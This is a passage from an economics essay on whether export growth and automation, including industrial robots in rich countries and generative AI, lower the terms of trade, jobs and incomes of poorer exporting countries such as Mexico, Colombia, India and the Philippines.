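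Keller reads the mining figures less favorably. Volumes grew far faster than prices, and Keller thinks mining is unlikely to have matched manufacturing's technical progress, so he concludes that exporters must have received less for what they gave up. But volume growth doesn't measure the cost of mining a ton of ore, which is needed to tell whether miners lost.

### Who keeps the gains from higher productivity

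Price series alone cannot show whether a country's loss came from its own growth, as in Bhagwati's case, or from changes abroad. The series here covers copper, cotton and wheat, whose supply depends on land and ore as much as on labor. Clothing and call-center services do not have those limits, so their prices might fall faster when many countries learn to produce them. The prices of manufactures from poor countries are more relevant evidence for a labor exporter.

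The closest match for automation in these data is the spread of synthetic materials. From the mid-1950s, chemical companies made substitutes for rubber, cotton, jute and wool out of petroleum, and Grilli and Yang describe the effect on prices of the natural products as devastating. Since 1900, agricultural raw materials had lost more than half of their purchasing power over manufactures. Growth abroad caused part of this loss, which lasted even when the oil shocks of the 1970s made petroleum expensive. The loss took decades, because companies had to build chemical plants and customers had to change their products. The data include no technology that clients could install as quickly as software, so they cannot be used to estimate how fast the price of a labor-intensive service might fall.

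Singer's mechanism carries over to products other than raw materials because it depends on many competing sellers and enough people willing to work at the going wage. Competition was weaker in metals, and for about 30 years after 1941 their prices rose relative to those of manufactures, even though mining and smelting became much more productive. Grilli and Yang attribute this to the few multinational companies that controlled the industry, and they suspect that this control weakened when new state-owned producers entered from the late 1960s. Oil exporters raised their prices far more in the 1970s by acting together through the OPEC cartel.

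Call centers in poorer countries are more like coffee growers than like OPEC. Suppose an agent handles 50 calls a day at 60 cents each, and an AI assistant that costs almost nothing raises this to 60 calls. If every rival center can buy the same assistant and plenty of people want the job at the current wage, the price falls to 50 cents. Foreign clients get the whole gain, and an agent's calls still bring in $30 a day. If the elasticity of foreign demand is 0.5, the lower price leads clients to buy only about 10% more calls, so the centers need 9% fewer agents. Whether the country ends up poorer then depends on what the agents who lose their jobs can earn elsewhere.

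## Has export growth in poor countries been immiserizing?

Since the 1970s, many poor countries have moved from exporting raw materials into manufacturing, partly to escape weak commodity prices. Developing countries' share of the world's manufactured exports rose from 12% in 1980 to 35% in 2016, according to *The Manufactures Terms of Trade and Global Value Chains* (Parra-Lancourt, 2021). Whether this move let them escape weak export prices depends on what happened to the prices of the manufactured goods they sold.

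### Prices of poor countries' manufactures

Sarkar and Singer (1991), in *Manufactured exports of developing countries and their terms of trade since 1965*, compared the prices of manufactures from developing and rich countries. According to Parra-Lancourt's summary, developing countries' prices fell relative to rich countries' by about 1% a year between 1970 and 1987. But developing countries exported so much more that the purchasing power of these exports grew by 10% a year, or about fivefold over the period.

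The article set off a long argument about data. The UN counts refined metals such as copper as manufactures, although their prices behave like those of raw materials. In *Manufactured Exports from Developing Countries and their Terms of Trade*, Athukorala (1991) re-examined the result, and in a later study found no trend after leaving out metals. Rowthorn concluded in 1997 that metals made very little difference after 1975. In *Manufactured exports of developing countries and their terms of trade since 1965: A comment*, Bleaney (1993) objected that the period ended during the debt crisis of the 1980s, when many developing countries devalued their currencies and their exports became cheaper in dollars. Sarkar and Singer replied that they still found a decline when they allowed for a break in 1982 and extended the data to 1989.

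Changes in quality are harder to correct for. The UN's figures are average values, and Kravis and Lipsey had found that such figures overstated the rise in rich countries' export prices by more than 1% a year over two decades. A bias of that size could account for all of the decline Sarkar and Singer found. But the quality of some poor countries' exports also improved, which would hide part of any fall in their prices.

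Later studies mostly found a decline too. Alfred Maizels and two co-authors found that developing countries' terms of trade in manufactures with the European Union worsened between 1979 and 1994. Maizels also found that, in trade with the US from 1981 to 1996, developing countries' terms of trade fell in the early 1980s and then stayed flat, while those of rich countries were flat at first and then improved. *Is Export Expansion of Manufactured Goods an Escape Route* (Chakraborty 2012) found a falling trend between 1975 and 2005.

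Parra-Lancourt extends the UN series to 2016. By then the ratio was about 50% below its 1980 level and 30% below its 2000 level, so it fell by about 30% both before and after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. After 2000, developing countries' prices hardly changed in dollars, while rich countries' prices rose. The rise was largest in Europe and began around the introduction of the euro, so the ratio partly reflects the exchange rate between the euro and the dollar. Parra-Lancourt treats the falls as permanent shocks, which would make the ratio's future path unpredictable, but the result of the paper's own statistical test is more consistent with a steady downward trend.

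The UN series is also thin, because only seven developing economies report their own price indexes, and China, Mexico and Malaysia are not among them. Parra-Lancourt therefore built new indexes from customs records for 52 economies that accounted for 90% of manufactured exports between 1995 and 2016. In these data, developing countries' relative prices fell for low-technology goods, which include clothing, and for high-technology goods, but held steady for goods in between. The fall for high-technology goods may be partly explained by how customs records classify exports, since a country that only assembles phones from imported parts is counted as a high-technology exporter.

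The longest series for clothing comes from the economists William Milberg and Deborah Winkler. They found that US import prices for clothing, shoes, textiles, furniture and similar goods fell by about 40% relative to American consumer prices between 1984 and 2006. This exaggerates exporters' losses, because American consumer prices include rents, haircuts and medical care, which garment exporters do not import.

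### What the lower prices cost

Suppose a country's manufactured exports are 30% of GDP and it imports only manufactures from rich countries. By the real-income rule, a 30% fall in its terms of trade over 16 years would lower its real income by about 10%, or 0.7% a year. The economies of Bangladesh, Cambodia and Vietnam, all large clothing exporters, grew by several times 0.7% a year after 2000.

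Their actual losses were probably smaller. Poor countries buy many of their manufactures from each other, and above all from China, which by 2015 supplied a fifth of the world's manufactured exports. The price index for rich countries' exports leaves out these cheaper imports.

Exporters also import much of what goes into their goods. Suppose a factory buys $3 of foreign fabric for a shirt it sells for $5. If fabric becomes 20% cheaper and the shirt's price falls to $4.40, the export price falls 12%, but the factory still has $2 left for wages and profit. Economists would need prices for the work done in each country to tell such cases from real losses. Parra-Lancourt notes that statistics on value added do not supply these prices.

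Milberg and Winkler think the structure of supply chains keeps that remaining $2 low. A few large retailers and brands design the product, choose among many competing factories and can move their orders elsewhere. Raphael Kaplinsky, who studies these chains, argued in 2000 that as more countries learned to manufacture, profits shifted to design, branding and retail. This is Singer's mechanism applied to factories. Like the original, it can hold down an exporter's wages without making the country poorer than before.

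South Korea went from a poor country to a rich one between 1967 and 2001, while its terms of trade declined. Sarkar (2005), in *Rising Manufacture Exports and Terms of Trade*, found that this decline occurred even though manufactures and electronics made up a growing share of the country's exports.

### Do exporters lower one another's prices?

The fallacy of composition applies to manufactured exports as well as agricultural ones. The economist Jörg Mayer warned in 2002 that if many developing countries, especially large ones, expanded labor-intensive exports at the same time, they might lose more from lower prices than they gained from selling more. Rich countries might also respond with trade barriers.

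Razmi and Blecker found in 2008 that most developing countries compete with other developing countries and much less with producers in rich ones. They argued that the fallacy of composition applies mainly to the large group of countries that export low-technology goods, and that a country can escape it by exporting higher-technology goods. But Saadi found in 2012 that many fast-growing countries had diversified into more sophisticated goods and their terms of trade still fell, because they entered those markets with cheaper versions.

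Other studies test for the effect of China. Giovannetti and Sanfilippo found in 2016 that Chinese competition affected the export prices of poor and middle-income countries at every level of technology, but those of rich countries only in low-technology goods. When Parra-Lancourt takes China out of the developing-country average, the relative price decline shrinks but does not disappear. China's own cheap goods therefore explain only part of the fall. The rest could come from competition with China, expansion by the other exporters, or cheaper inputs, and these causes cannot be separated using a price index alone.

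Chichilnisky (1984), in *North-South Trade and Basic Needs*, explains why even strong foreign demand might not help. In this model, industrial growth in rich countries can lead a poor country to export more labor-intensive goods but earn less from them. Workers in the poor country also consume the goods they make. If the price falls, their wages fall too and they buy less, which leaves more to export at the lower price. The result requires particular differences in technology and labor markets between the two regions, and Chichilnisky fitted the model to trade between just one pair of countries, Sri Lanka and the United Kingdom.

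The evidence that exporters compete with each other is much better than the evidence on how much they lose as a result. The most useful results on these losses come from models of China's growth, described below.

### Searches for immiserizing growth

A more direct approach is to look for countries whose output grew while their people became worse off. Jawaid, Qureshi and Ali (2021), in *Does immiserizing growth exist?*, note that few economists have tried. The main difficulty is measuring welfare when prices change, which economists usually do by inferring it from what people chose to buy.

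Suppose people buy 10 kilos of rice at $1 each and 5 shirts at $2 each, spending $20. A few years later they buy 12 kilos of rice and 3 shirts. At the old prices that would have cost $18, so they could have afforded it before but chose something else. They must be worse off now, assuming their tastes have not changed. If output grew in the meantime, the growth was immiserizing. Sometimes neither year's purchases were affordable in the other year, and then the method gives no answer.

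Sawada applied this method to national data. The 2003 working paper identified 34 episodes of immiserizing growth, and the published version, *The immiserizing growth* (Sawada 2009), identified 26. In both versions, most were in Africa and Latin America. The published version also tested whether immiserizing growth is common enough to contradict standard growth models, which rule it out, and found its overall probability to be minimal.

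Even 26 is probably too high a count of episodes in which export growth was immiserizing. A government that is fighting a war or repaying foreign debt can cause consumption to fall while output grows, and many Latin American countries had to repay debt in the 1980s. Some of the episodes may well involve falling export prices, but the count does not separate them from the rest.

Pryor found immiserizing growth relatively rare, but he counted only cases in which a loss from the terms of trade outweighs the gain from growth over the long term. Shaffer (2017), in *Immiserizing Growth*, gives a much higher figure of 15% to 35% of cases because he counts growth that brings little or no gain to the poorest people in a country, which can happen even when the country as a whole becomes much richer.

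Todorova (2010), in *World Demand as a Determinant of Immiserizing Growth*, estimated demand for Brazil's exports of green coffee and compared the result with other estimates for the whole world. Todorova concluded that growth could be immiserizing only for a few products with inelastic demand, such as food and oil, and that exporters of manufactures face little risk. This is reassuring for a clothing exporter that expands alone, but less so for several that expand together.

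Tokarick's simulations for twenty countries, in which only Tunisia lost, concern tariffs, not falling export prices. But Tokarick also raises a related danger for countries that try to attract foreign factories. In 1977 Brecher and Díaz-Alejandro showed that if a small country protects a capital-intensive industry with a tariff, an inflow of foreign capital must make it poorer when the investors take home the full, untaxed return. Tokarick cites an estimate that tax incentives cost Eastern Caribbean governments revenue worth 9.5% to 16% of GDP a year.

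### How much of China's growth went abroad

China is the largest case of export growth in a labor-intensive economy, and it was big enough to move world prices. If Singer's mechanism were strong, foreigners would have received much of the benefit of China's rising productivity.

Hsieh and Ossa (2016), in *A Global View of Productivity Growth in China*, estimated productivity growth in each Chinese industry between 1995 and 2007, mainly from a survey of industrial firms. They then applied these estimates to a model of the 14 largest economies and the rest of the world that matches actual trade between them, changing only China's productivity. One version of the model lets new firms enter any industry, which represents the long run, and the other fixes the number of firms.

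China's real income rose by 254% in the long-run version and 218% in the short-run version. The average effect on other countries was almost exactly zero. The largest loss was Canada's (0.23%) and the largest gain was South Korea's (0.23%), both in the long-run version.

One reason is that other countries still bought little from China. In 2007 Chinese goods made up only 1.3% of their total spending on goods and services. The other reason is that productivity did not grow especially fast in industries where China was already a strong exporter. In textiles and leather it grew by 2.2% a year, compared with 3.5% in the median industry. Hsieh and Ossa suggest that China's exports of simple goods expanded mainly because trade barriers fell.

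The results depend a good deal on the model, as earlier drafts of the same study show.

| Version | Period | Effect on other countries' real income | Their share of the world's gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2011 draft | 1992–2007 | +0.48% on average | 2.2% |
| September 2011 draft | 1995–2007 | −1.2% to +3.6%, by region | 3.0% |
| 2016, firms can enter | 1995–2007 | −0.03% on average | −0.4% |
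| 2016, fixed number of firms | 1995–2007 | +0.02% on average | 0.2% |

The first draft estimated that productivity in the median Chinese industry grew 15% a year. The final version's estimate is much lower, mainly because it accounts for purchased inputs. When steel mills improve, carmakers also produce more, and the earlier method counted this as productivity growth in carmaking. But in every version, China kept at least 97% of the gains.

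Hsieh and Ossa's sample is less informative about the countries most at risk. It groups Honduras, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka into a single "rest of the world", and the calculation covers China's productivity but not its entry into world markets. di Giovanni and colleagues address both problems by comparing the actual world with one in which China does not trade. Besides Honduras and El Salvador, the losers include Sri Lanka, Vietnam, Mauritius, Bulgaria and Portugal. All nine losing countries have large textile and clothing industries. Across the sample, countries whose exports resemble China's gained less or lost more, while countries that sell what China buys, such as Peru, Chile and Australia, were among the largest winners.

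The largest loss, 0.27% of real income in Honduras, is about what a country that exports 27% of its GDP would lose if its export prices fell by 1%. The median country in a model of this type gains 4.5% from trade as a whole. Vietnam is among the losers, but its income grew rapidly in these years. The model implies only that Vietnam would have been slightly richer if China had stayed out of world trade.

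In these models, China keeps its gains because higher productivity raises Chinese wages. In the simulation by di Giovanni and colleagues in which all Chinese industries improve at the same rate, other countries would gain up to 2% if Chinese wages and returns to capital did not change. But the higher wages make Chinese goods more expensive again, which cancels almost the whole gain abroad.

This result depends on full employment. If millions of farmers are willing to take factory jobs at the current wage, wages rise more slowly and foreigners get more of the benefit, as Singer argued. Hsieh and Ossa acknowledge that their model leaves out China's migration from farms to cities. They expect that including it would make Chinese goods cheaper for other countries but also move more industry to China, harming its competitors. An importer would gain from the first effect and lose from the second,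 but a rival garment exporter would lose from both, so the models may understate the losses of countries such as Honduras.

### Growth and a country's own export prices

China could be a special case. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, studied how growth affects export prices across many countries. In their model, countries specialize in different goods, and a country that accumulates capital faster than average sells more of its goods, but at a lower price. This lowers the return on capital and discourages further investment, which keeps countries' incomes from drifting ever further apart.

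They estimate that, other things equal, when a country grows one percentage point faster, its terms of trade fall by about 0.7 percentage points. If exports grow in line with output, this implies an elasticity of foreign demand of about 1.4. That is within the 1 to 2 range of older studies and far below the 26 that Panagariya and colleagues estimated for Bangladesh's textiles and clothing. The estimate compares countries that grow at different speeds, so it leaves out any price fall that affects all exporters of a product equally when they expand together.

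An effect of this size reduces the gains from growth but does not make growth harmful. A country that exports 30% of its GDP loses 0.2 points of each extra point of growth through lower export prices, and one that exports 60% loses just over 0.4. The whole gain would disappear only if exports were more than 140% of GDP, as they are in trading hubs such as Hong Kong and Singapore, where many exports are re-exported imports. Growth would have to lower the terms of trade by nearly five times the average estimate to make the first country poorer.

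## What industrial robots in rich countries did to exporters

Industrial robots are the best-documented example of automation in countries that buy another country's exports. Several studies have examined how robots in the United States and Europe affected workers in Latin America, and most found lost jobs or lower pay in the industries that competed with the robots. It is much less clear whether whole countries became poorer.

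### Comparing regions

Most of these studies borrow their method from *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), which compared local labor markets within the United States. Manufacturers install most of their robots in a few industries, above all carmaking, so a city of car plants is far more exposed than a city of insurance offices. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

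Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, applied the idea to foreign robots, using data on Mexico from 1990 to 2015. Nobody records how many American robots compete with workers in each Mexican town, so Faber estimated it from the town's industries. For example, if American electronics firms install 10,000 robots and Mexican goods equal 2% of American electronics output, the method counts 200 of those robots as competing with Mexico. It then assigns 5% of the 200, or 10 robots, to a town with 5% of Mexico's electronics export jobs. If the town has 10,000 workers, its exposure is one robot per thousand workers.

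The comparison shows the effect of robots only if exposed towns would otherwise have had the same job growth as similar towns elsewhere. There is good reason to doubt this in Mexico, because the North American Free Trade Agreement, which took effect in 1994, and the surge in China's exports after 2001 both affected factory towns more than farming towns. Faber controlled for tariff cuts, Chinese competition and the spread of computers. With these controls, Faber found no sign that jobs in the exposed towns were already on a different path between 1970 and 1990, before robots were common.

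Causation could also run the other way, since American firms may buy robots because Mexican workers have become scarce. Faber therefore predicted American robot adoption from adoption in the same industries in nine European countries, which buy little from Mexico, and used only the predicted part in the estimates. This works if the supply of Mexican workers doesn't affect European firms' robot purchases, and if those purchases don't directly reduce Mexico's sales.

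### Mexico

Faber estimates that one more competing American robot per thousand workers lowered the share of working-age people in Mexico with a private-sector job by 0.58 percentage points over a decade. The average Mexican's local labor market was exposed to 0.3 more such robots per thousand workers each decade, which implies a loss of 0.43 points over 25 years, or about 270,000 jobs. The range is roughly 140,000 to 400,000 jobs, counting only sampling error. The share of people with such jobs still rose by 6.5 points over the period, so robots only slowed its growth.

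The whole effect comes from the years after 2000. The estimate for the 1990s is close to zero, but its margin of error is almost three points either way, so a large effect is still possible. The result holds when Faber leaves out any single industry or compares each town only with itself in the other period.

Machine operators with little schooling lost the most jobs, and some of them seem to have found work in shops, crafts and other services. The working-age population also grew more slowly in exposed places, probably because people left or stopped arriving, although this result disappears when Faber allows each place its own trend.

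If robots are the cause, exports should be lower too. Faber finds that average exposure reduced export growth between 2004 and 2014 by about $1,600 per worker, compared with actual growth of $8,200 per worker. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on jobs. The effect vanishes when Faber gives small towns the same weight as large cities, and is no longer statistically significant among the 251 local labor markets that had export factories in 1990. The customs data also do not record where each town's exports went, though about 80% of Mexico's exports go to the US.

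Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, also studied Mexico and reached a milder conclusion. They found that one more American robot per thousand workers lowered growth in exports per worker to the US by 6.7%. Formal jobs fell in places whose occupations were easy to automate, but manufacturing jobs rose elsewhere, and overall employment did not fall. The results may differ partly because Faber used the location of industries in 1990, before robots mattered, while Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler used data from 2000 and 2004. Faber also found that exports suffered, so they disagree mainly about whether displaced workers found other jobs.

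### Colombia and Brazil

Colombia is a cleaner test because its factories had only 124 robots in 2016. About a third of its exports go to the US. *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (2021) used social security records for formal workers from 2011 to 2016. In industries and places exposed to American robots, workers earned less and were slightly less likely to have a formal job. If one of the least exposed areas became as exposed as one of the most exposed, wages would fall by about 1.8% and formal employment by 0.2%. The effects were larger in places that had exported more to the US.

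When the study added up exposure across all the industries in a local labor market, it found no statistically significant effect on jobs or wages. One reason is that the affected industries are small. Carmakers and electronics firms together employed less than half a percent of Colombia's formal workers. Other firms may also have gained from cheaper American machinery and materials.

*US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries* (Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo, 2025), a later version of this research, changed the method and some of the conclusions. It followed 2.9 million people who had formal jobs in 2009. By 2016, workers in highly exposed industries had earned 1.4% less in total than workers in industries with little exposure, although they had not spent less time in work. Workers who moved to another firm in the same industry avoided the loss, while those who moved to another region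 lost the most. The earlier version found the largest effects in small and medium-sized firms, but in the new one the earnings losses are twice as large in firms with more than 250 employees. The finding that American robots lowered pay is therefore more reliable than any finding about which workers lost.

Kugler and colleagues also find that exposed industries exported less to the US, mainly in what they call the primary sector, which normally means farming and mining. This fits poorly with the idea that robots took over factory work, because American farms and mines had very few robots. Something else that reduced American demand for Colombian raw materials in those years could explain part of the fall.

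*Does automation lead to de-industrialization in emerging economies?* (Stemmler, 2019) separates Brazil's exports of finished goods from its exports of inputs. Foreign robots reduced manufacturing jobs in Brazil because foreigners bought fewer finished goods, and increased mining jobs because foreign factories needed more raw materials. Stemmler's *Essays on Technological Change and Trade in Development Economics* (2022) also attributes both shifts to changes in demand for each region's exports. Stemmler warns that these shifts could push a country out of manufacturing before it becomes rich. Brazil's own robots replaced unskilled factory workers and widened the pay gap between them and skilled workers.

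The losses also appear in a wider sample. *The impact of automation on labour market outcomes in emerging countries* covers 16 industries in ten emerging countries from 2008 to 2014 and concludes that foreign robots reduced employment.

The next table gives the main estimates for Mexico and Colombia, with 95% confidence intervals. The studies define exposure differently, so the sizes of their estimates are not directly comparable.

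| Study | Change in exposure | Outcome | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faber, Mexico, 1990–2015 | One more robot per thousand workers | Share of working-age people with a private job, per decade | −0.58 points | −0.85 to −0.31 |
| Faber, Mexico, 2004–2014 | One more robot per thousand workers | Exports per worker | −$2,610 | −$4,630 to −$590 |
| *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics*, 2011–2016 | One more unit in a worker's industry and area | Chance of a formal job | −0.16 points | −0.24 to −0.08 |
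| Same study | One more unit in a worker's industry and area | Wages | −2.0% | −3.2% to −0.8% |
| Same study | One more unit across all local industries | Wages | −0.7% | −3.3% to +1.8% |
| Kugler and colleagues, Colombia, 2009–2016 | From low to high exposure | Total earnings over the period | −1.4% | −2.7% to −0.1% |
| Kugler and colleagues | One more robot per thousand workers | Exports to the US | −1.0% | −1.4% to −0.6% |

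### Why imports from poorer countries can still rise

Studies that compare rich countries with each other are more encouraging. *Robots, tasks, and trade* (Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers, 2023) examined how robot use varies across countries and industries. When an industry in a rich country used more robots, it imported more from less developed countries, and its exports to those countries rose even more.

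In their model, firms make inputs and then turn them into finished goods, and robots can do some of the work. A robot that replaces a worker in a poor country reduces that country's exports, but it also makes the final product cheaper, so customers buy more of it and the manufacturer needs more of every input that robots do not make.

For example, suppose an American carmaker buys parts from Mexico for every car. Robots lower the price of the car by 5%, and buyers respond by purchasing 10% more cars. If the robots only do work that Americans used to do, Mexico sells 10% more parts. If they also replace a quarter of the Mexican parts in each car, Mexico's sales fall by 17.5%, since 1.10 × 0.75 = 0.825. Mexico sells more only if robots replace less than about 9% of its parts in each car. If buyers had purchased only 2.5% more cars, the limit would be about 2.4%.

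*North-South Trade* (2023) finds, in records of individual Latin American exporters, that firms exported less when the customer country's robots were in their own industry and more when the robots were in industries connected to it through the supply chain. The Colombian results point the same way. Workers exposed to American robots clearly lost earnings in industries that exported finished goods, while the loss in industries that exported inputs was smaller and not statistically significant.

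The two sets of results can therefore both be right. A Mexican export factory often assembles American components and ships the product back, and industrial robots can do that assembly. A Brazilian mine sells something that no robot can replace, so it gains when foreign factories expand. The effect also depends on which country is buying. Faber notes that when Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers looked at the US alone, more robots did not lead to more imports from developing countries. The gains they found come from the other rich countries, while the losses in Mexico and Colombia come from American robots.

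The methods also measure different things. Comparing regions within a country misses any gain that all regions share. Suppose a fifth of a country's people live in exposed regions, robots cost those regions 1% of their income, and cheaper imported machinery raises income by 0.5% everywhere. The comparison shows exposed regions falling 1% behind, yet the country is 0.3% richer. The comparison can also understate the loss if people who lose their jobs move to other regions and lower wages there, since that narrows the gap between regions.

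Faber acknowledges that the figure of 270,000 jobs leaves out the benefits of lower prices. But comparing industries across rich countries also has a limitation, because total imports from poorer countries can rise even when some of those countries sell less. For example, China could sell more parts while Honduras sells fewer finished goods.

In a 2018 version of their work, Artuc, Bastos and Rijkers concluded from simulations with their model that robots in rich countries may raise wages and welfare in poorer ones. The result depends on the model's assumptions about trade as well as on data, and such calibrated models need separate treatment.

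### Is production moving back?

The 2021 study of Colombia gives an example of reshoring, which means moving production back to a company's home country. Group Phoenix, a packaging company, moved work from Colombia to Virginia in 2016. It invested $48.7 million and created 145 American jobs, or about $336,000 per job. The plastics industry, which includes packaging, uses many robots, but Virginia's governor credited a local manufacturing hub for the decision.

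Broader evidence also links robots to reshoring. *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* cites a 2018 study by Krenz, Prettner and Strulik of 43 countries and nine manufacturing industries. The study found that one more robot per thousand workers was associated with 3.5% more reshoring, which benefited skilled workers in rich countries but not unskilled ones. Kinkel and co-authors surveyed 3,313 manufacturers in seven European countries and found that those with robots were less likely to move production outside Europe. Faber cites another survey in which European firms named automation among their top three reasons for reshoring.

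These results do not prove that robots caused companies to return. A firm may buy robots because it has already decided to keep producing near its customers. Robots can also make a firm more willing to expand abroad. Stapleton (2020), in *Essays on technology, trade and labour markets*, studied Spanish manufacturers between 1990 and 2016. Related work by Stapleton and Webb found that firms that adopted robots became more productive and imported more from developing countries. Hallward-Driemeier and Nayyar (2019) found that during the 2000s, greater use of robots in rich countries was associated with more investment by those countries' firms in poorer countries.

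It makes little difference to an exporting country such as Mexico whether a US company moves a factory home or never builds it there. Faber's figures cannot separate the two. The number of companies that announce a return probably understates the loss to exporters, because it leaves out factories that would have moved abroad but did not.

Reshoring does not give rich countries their old factory jobs back either. In *Robots and reshoring*, Chen and Frey compared eight European countries and found that robots generally reduced manufacturing employment. Total employment fell significantly in local markets in Italy, Norway and the UK, but not in Germany, Sweden, Denmark, Finland or Spain. An exporter can therefore lose work that no worker abroad gains. The gains go to buyers, who pay less, and to the owners of the robots.

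### Robots in China

The data in the studies above mostly end by 2016 and cover robots in the US and Europe, but most new robots now go to Asia. According to International Federation of Robotics figures in *The Agentic Economy* (2026), companies installed 542,076 industrial robots in 2024. Asia, mainly China, accounted for 74% of them, Europe for 16% and the Americas for 9%. About 4.7 million industrial robots were in use worldwide.

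For a garment or electronics exporter, China is a rival as well as a customer. As Chinese wages rose, other poor countries could expect to take over some of its labor-intensive work, but robots may allow Chinese factories to keep that work. In the trade models of China's growth, rising Chinese wages kept prices up and limited the harm to competitors such as Honduras. If robots replace some of the labor in Chinese factories, wages rise less and competitors are less protected. The supply-chain effect would still help countries that sell China copper, components or other inputs. None of the studies of Mexico, Colombia or Brazil estimates the net effect of Chinese robots, and results for American robots are a poor guide because China competes with labor exporters in many more products than the United States does.

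Robots may not always reduce jobs where firms install them. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes work by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, who found that cheaper robots raised employment in the industries that adopted them, because those industries grew enough to hire more people. An emerging economy that uses robots may win orders this way, at the expense of exporters that do not.

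### Prices, national income and the work robots did

Nearly all of these studies measure jobs, wages and the value of exports, and none of the regional ones measures export prices. A 10% fall in the value of exports could mean that a country sold 10% less at the same price and moved some workers into other work, or that it exported the same amount at a 10% lower price. The second case is usually worse for national income.

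The 270,000 lost jobs were a little over 1% of Mexico's private employment, which averaged about 22 million between 1990 and 2015. Even if none of these people had found other work, the loss of their labor would have lowered output by roughly 1% by 2015, or less than 0.1% a year since 2000. Lower export prices could have done more damage. Mexico's exports to the US were about 30% of its GDP in 2015, so by the real-income rule a 5% fall in their price relative to imports would lower real income by 1.5%. Cheaper American goods would have the opposite effect. Faber's data can't show which of these price effects was larger, so they can't establish whether American robots made Mexico as a whole poorer.

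The robots in these studies also did a narrow set of tasks, typically welding, painting, pressing, assembling, sealing and packaging. The federation counts reprogrammable machines that move along at least three axes, and excludes single-purpose machines and software, including AI. Carmakers owned more than 40% of American robots throughout the period of the first Colombian study, and the textile industry had very few. The exports Mexico lost were mainly electronics and cars. These results therefore provide little evidence about clothing, the main export of many of the poorest labor-exporting economies, because hardly any robots competed with garment workers.

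Faber calculates that only about 5% of the robots in the US competed with Mexican workers. This assumes that one robot does the work of six Americans and that an American manufacturing worker produces as much as four Mexican workers, so each competing robot replaces 24 Mexican workers. At that rate, about 11,000 robots would account for all 270,000 lost jobs. A robot that could do most of the work in an export factory would compete with far more people. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* cautions against applying estimates for conventional robots to humanoid ones.

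Installation has also slowed the spread of robots. Faber cites an estimate that fitting a robot into a production line costs another 40% to 150% of its purchase price, and the specialists who do this work are easier to find in the US than in Mexico. This gives American firms a reason to install robots at home, where they most reduce an exporter's sales.

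## Service exports since generative AI

Unlike industrial robots, generative AI (the kind of software behind chatbots) can do a growing share of the work of writing code and answering customers' calls, which are among the main services that India and the Philippines sell abroad. Export revenue in both countries has kept rising since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but prices for some of the work have fallen and hiring has slowed.

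### Export revenue in India

The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, surveys software exporters every year. Business Standard's *India's software services exports rise 8.2% to $221.4 bn in FY26* (2026) gives the latest results, for the financial year from April 2025 to March 2026. The companies that responded account for about 89% of these exports.

| Exports, billion dollars | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
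|---|---|---|---|
| IT services | 125.5 | 131.3 | 147.0 |
| Business process outsourcing | 50.1 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
| Engineering services | 9.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 |
| Software products | 5.5 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| Total | 190.7 | 204.7 | 221.4 |

Total exports grew by 7.3% in 2024–25 and by 8.2% in 2025–26. Growth in IT services, such as writing and maintaining software for clients, rose from 5% to 12%. Growth in business process outsourcing (BPO), which covers call centers, bookkeeping and other office work, fell from 11% to less than 1%.

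A single flat year could have many causes, but the drop in one small category of business process outsourcing (BPO) looks more like automation. Exports of medical transcription and document management fell from 67 billion rupees to 11 billion in 2024–25. Speech recognition does transcription well, but such a steep fall could also mean that a few companies reported the same work under another heading. Exports in the catch-all category for other BPO work grew by far more than the amount of this fall.

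More recent figures cover all services, including travel and transport. India's services exports were $39.3 billion in September 2026, up 7.2% on a year earlier, after growth of 13.7% in August, according to webindia123's *India's services exports rise 7.2% to USD 39.3 billion in September* (2026). India's services trade surplus rose from $50.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $53.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Standard's *India's current account deficit at $19.2 bn in Sept quarter* (2026).

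### Revenue and jobs in the Philippines

The Philippine outsourcing industry earned $40 billion in 2025 and employed about 1.9 million people, according to its own association, IBPAP. Call centers and related office work accounted for 1.68 million of those workers, after adding about 60,000 that year. The economist J.C. Punongbayan gives these figures in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (The Straits Times, 2026).

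In July 2026 IBPAP cut its targets for 2028 (Ammachchi, *The Philippine Paradox*, 2026; Quiambao, *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*, 2026). In September it published forecasts for 2026 and 2027, which appeared in the Manila newspaper 菲律宾商报 (*2027年行業收入將達450億美元*, 2026). The last column of the table shows revenue per worker.

| | Revenue, billion dollars | Workers, millions | Revenue per worker |
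|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 40.0 | 1.90 | $21,100 |
| 2026, forecast | 42.3 | 1.94 | $21,800 |
| 2027, forecast | 45.0 | 1.99 | $22,600 |
| 2028, new low case | 43.3 | 1.85 | $23,400 |
| 2028, new high case | 50.5 | 2.14 | $23,600 |
| 2028, target set in 2022 | 59.0 | 2.50 | $23,600 |

IBPAP's president, Jack Madrid, says revenue will grow faster than the workforce because AI makes each worker's output more valuable. He gives the hypothetical example of a job that took 100 people and now takes 70. But the association's new targets for 2028 imply fewer jobs than the targets it set in 2022, with almost the same revenue per worker. In the low case, both revenue and jobs in 2028 would be below the forecasts for 2027.

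Through 2025, revenue grew only slightly faster than employment. According to Ammachchi, revenue grew by 9.2% and employment by 8.2% in 2023, compared with 5% and 4.4% in 2025. Both growth rates roughly halved, but the gap between them stayed at one percentage point or less and widens only in the forecasts.

Employment totals can also understate lost work. Philippine law lets an employer suspend workers for up to six months without dismissing them, a practice the industry calls "floating status". Ammachchi reports allegations that the American company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call center workers. Dozens of former employees say they lost their jobs after one client, Verizon, ended its contract.

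### When a lower price is a loss

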